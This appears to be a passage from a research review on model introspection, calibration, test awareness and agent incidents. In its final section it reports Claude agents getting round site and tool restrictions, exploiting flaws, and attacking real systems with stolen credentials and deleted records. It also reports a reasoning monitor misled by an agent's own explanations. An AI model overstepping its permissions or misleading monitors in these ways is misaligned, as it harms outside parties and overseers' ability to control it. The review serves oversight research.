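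Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, suspected that models in such experiments respond to anything unusual, whatever its source. They added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but they left its activations unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, with very few false positives in ordinary control trials, but they also reported injected thoughts in the new trials. When given a choice between an injected thought, a manipulated prompt and no manipulation, Llama did little better than chance and chose "injected thought" too often, while Qwen strongly preferred "no manipulation". The researchers could not test the Claude model Lindsey used because it is not available outside Anthropic.

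Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, reached a compatible conclusion about large open models. The models could detect that something was wrong but could not reliably identify it, and their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple".

These results count more against introspection than against using a model's general sense that something is odd as a warning. An overseer could use that warning even if the model misidentified the cause, as long as a person then investigated. But a prompt that tells a model it is obsessed with something is blatantly odd, and none of these experiments tests a situation that looks ordinary but is unfamiliar in one important respect.

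Singh and colleagues also re-examined tests in which models predict labels that researchers derived from the models' own activations. In one such test, a simple classifier that received only the input words did at least as well as the model. An overseer could therefore learn as much from a simple outside monitor as from a self-report of that sort.

### Where the ability to report comes from

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang et al., 2026) traces how open models detect injected thoughts. "Gate" features produce a default answer of "no". Other features, which respond to many different disturbances, can suppress the gates and let the model answer "yes". The mechanism for names in Claude 3.5 Haiku is similar but has the opposite default. Haiku declines to answer unless something seems familiar, whereas these models answer "no" unless there is enough evidence of a disturbance.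 Haiku's default is safer for an overseer because it leads to caution even when a situation activates no relevant features.

Unlike the other studies here, this one also varied the training, so it provides some evidence about causes. OLMo 3.1 32B is an open model whose developers published a version from each stage of training. The table shows how much more often different versions reported an injected thought when one was present than when none was.

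| Version of OLMo 3.1 32B | Detection rate minus false positive rate |
|---|---|
| Developers' version after SFT | −11.5 points |
| Developers' version after DPO | +9.8 points |
| SFT version, with more SFT on the preferred answers | −13.5 points |
| SFT version, with DPO on pairs of answers | +14.4 points |
| SFT version, with DPO on reversed pairs | −21.8 points |

A negative figure means that the model reported injected thoughts more often when there were none than when there were some. DPO, a form of preference training, made the reports informative, while SFT on the preferred answers did not. So preference training may improve these reports, even though earlier experiments suggested that it can make a model's confidence less accurate.

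Post-training can also suppress a model's reports about its internal states. Macar and colleagues suspected that models learn to deny having thoughts or internal states as they learn to refuse requests. When they removed the direction in Gemma 3 27B's activations that produces refusals, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false positive rate rose from 0% to 7.3%. A model's statement that it notices nothing unusual may therefore partly reflect how it has learned to talk about itself.

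A classifier that reads a model's activations can sometimes detect a disturbance that the model does not report. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave OLMo 3 32B nine sentences, altered its activations during one of them, and asked which one. Early in pre-training, a simple classifier of this kind was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were at chance (11.1%). By the end of pre-training, the classifier was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%. When the researchers altered the activations six layers later in the network, the fully pre-trained model was right only 37.7% of the time.

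The classifier learned from 288 labelled examples of exactly this kind of disturbance, which an overseer would not have in a new situation. The experiment still shows that a model's failure to report something is poor evidence that it is absent from the model's activations.

### Predicting their own refusals

Injected thoughts are artificial, but a model can also predict behavior that matters in ordinary use, such as whether it will refuse a request. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, wrote 300 requests on sensitive topics, from clearly safe to clearly harmful, with three wordings of each. Four models predicted whether they would refuse each request, then received it in a fresh conversation. The table shows how often their predictions were right.

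| Model | All requests | Requests refused 20–40% of the time | Requests refused 60–80% of the time | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 0.048 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 77.8% | 78.8% | 0.017 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 66.0% | 69.1% | 0.095 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 55.6% | 66.7% | 0.216 |

The overall figures are impressive, but an overseer most needs a warning where the model's behaviour is inconsistent. Each request had three wordings, and for most requests in the two middle columns, the model refused one or two of them. Always predicting the more common outcome for such a request would be right about 67% of the time. GPT-5.2 did about that well, and the Claude models did 8 to 12 percentage points better.

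Gondil also found almost no requests with a refusal rate between 40% and 60%, and concluded that models' behaviour is rarely truly ambiguous. But three attempts at a request can only give a refusal rate of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so this finding is weak evidence that ambiguity is rare.

A model can also predict its refusals accurately without self-knowledge, since harmful requests are usually easy to recognise. Gondil reports refusal rates of 0.3% for borderline requests and 57% for "likely harmful" ones. If we assume that safer requests were never refused and clearly harmful ones always were, a rule that predicts refusal for the two most harmful levels and compliance for the rest would be right about 93% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4's own predictions were no more accurate than this rule.

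Confidence was useful for finding Claude Sonnet 4.5's mistakes but nearly useless for finding GPT-5.2's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its highest confidence to 85% of its predictions, and 98.3% of those were right. A person who checked the other 15% would have found about two-thirds of its mistakes. Checking every GPT-5.2 prediction below the highest confidence would have found only a fifth of its mistakes.

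The results also depend on what counts as a refusal. GPT-5.2 often declined part of a request and helped with the rest. When Gondil counted only full refusals, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to 56.8%.

### What developers publish about uncertainty

Outsiders could compare models more easily if developers published calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, looked for such results in the reports on nine model families:

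- GPT-5.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS, from OpenAI;
- Claude Sonnet 4.6, from Anthropic;
- Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemma 3, from Google;
- DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 3.

Every report in Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense's review had dozens of results on capabilities and safety, but none had any on calibration. The 2023 GPT-4 report had included before-and-after calibration graphs, but later releases did not follow its example. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense call their review an illustration and acknowledge that they may have missed isolated cases. Several of the companies have since released newer models.

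Calibration measures need only a confidence level and a mark of right or wrong for each answer. Most multiple-choice, short-answer, mathematics and coding benchmarks can already supply both, so the omission is not mainly a technical problem. Confidence and correctness are harder to define for long, open-ended answers.

Some benchmarks instead penalise wrong answers more than "I don't know", which removes the usual reward for guessing. A single score from such a benchmark still mixes knowledge with caution. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and "I don't know" scores zero. Here are two imaginary models on 100 questions:

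| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score | Share of questions not answered correctly on which it abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledgeable guesser | 70 | 30 | 0 | 40 | 0% |
| Cautious model | 45 | 5 | 50 | 40 | 91% |

The scores are equal, but only the cautious model gives a useful warning when it can't answer correctly, so an overseer would need the three counts as well as the score. These counts cover only the benchmark's questions. A model that answers "I don't know" to questions about obscure facts may not stop when a task becomes unfamiliar.

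Average calibration can also miss rare actions. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite work showing that advanced models can take actions to which they assign very low probabilities. If a model does something harmful once in 10,000 cases, those cases can change its expected calibration error by at most 0.0001.

### Recognising a test

Models often recognise tests without mentioning it, so recognising a situation is different from reporting it. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B. One of them separated test prompts from prompts in real use with an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.58 for prompt length alone. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes a newer result from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit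 transcripts, an examination of the model's internal state linked awareness of being tested to a choice the model made, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, these figures don't show how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied agents that met warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in tests than in comparable situations in real use, although one might expect models to be more careful when they recognise a test. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true purpose changed its success rate substantially in one direction, and telling it a false purpose changed the rate substantially in the other.

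Knowing that a situation is unusual may not help a model much unless it also correctly understands what matters in that situation. Agents may behave less badly in real use than they do in tests.

### What agents did on real systems

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes four kinds of action by Claude:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
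- submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have;
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to get around limits in its own web tool.

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judges that the known cases had minimal real-world impact. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has cut off live web access in its internal evaluations.

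A restriction is an unusually clear sign that an agent should stop or ask, but in the last two kinds of case, Claude found a way around it. A workaround does not show whether the model realised that the site was real.

Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of four more serious incidents addresses this question directly. In each, a Claude model was doing a security exercise to find a secret on a target machine. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. The prompts did not specify which systems the model was allowed to attack.

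| Model | Did it recognise that the systems were real? | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It repeatedly said that they were simulated, despite clear evidence | Published a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed, and used stolen credentials to enter a company's database |
| Internal research model | It ran tests, wrongly concluded that it was on a copy of the whole internet, and later realised its mistake | Broke into outside systems, then stopped when it realised they were real |
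| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes, but it assumed that the target was part of the exercise | Attacked a real company, downloaded user data and deleted records |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Not yet analysed in the same depth | Broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task |

The models failed in different ways. Opus 4.7 recognised the situation but did not check whether it had permission. When Anthropic reran parts of its task with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead with the attack significantly less often. The research model stopped, but it continued the attack in most reruns, so its good conduct may have been luck. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to stop, but its request had no effect because nobody had provided a way to act on it.

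In the hardest case, Mythos 5, Anthropic edited the evidence in the model's transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model then acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When it saw signs of the real internet, it sometimes reasoned that its next step would work whether or not the internet was real.

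When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from the incident on its own, without the earlier conversation, they were much more likely to identify a real system than the agent had been during the task. So the model could recognise the situation, but was much worse at doing so in the middle of a long task. An overseer could perhaps make use of this by regularly showing a fresh copy of the model the latest evidence, without the agent's explanation of it.

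An agent's explanation of its actions can mislead a monitor, so leaving it out matters. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads agents' reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Other safeguards did better when tested on the transcripts. The classifiers Anthropic uses with a later model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth. But Anthropic ran these tests after it knew what had happened, so they don't show how the safeguards would handle a new kind of incident.

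The company also withdrew part of its July explanation, which said that Claude apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. The company now says it should not have based such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on Claude's own statements. When questioned afterwards, Mythos 5 gave inconsistent answers, and it admitted possible harm more readily if told that no outside observer would see its answers. Analyses of its internal state weakly suggested that it had sometimes sounded more certain than it was.

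Anthropic then built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated. The lower rate is encouraging, but the test can't show whether they would recognise the real internet and stop.

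Even with access to its own training data, Anthropic could not find a single root cause of the biased reasoning. In a separate test, it found that adding more alignment training to reinforcement learning reduced such reasoning, which may partly explain the improvement in newer models.

None of this shows how often agents recognise unfamiliar situations. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged. The search found no others as serious as the four incidents. But in most of those transcripts the model probably had no chance to cause similar harm, and a search for serious incidents does not count the times when a model noticed something wrong and stopped. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four.

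Counting how often a deployed agent stops to ask for clarification would have the opposite gap. Each request shows that the agent found something unclear, but the count leaves out cases where it should have asked and did not. To estimate how many there were, someone would have to review a random sample of the tasks the agent completed without asking.
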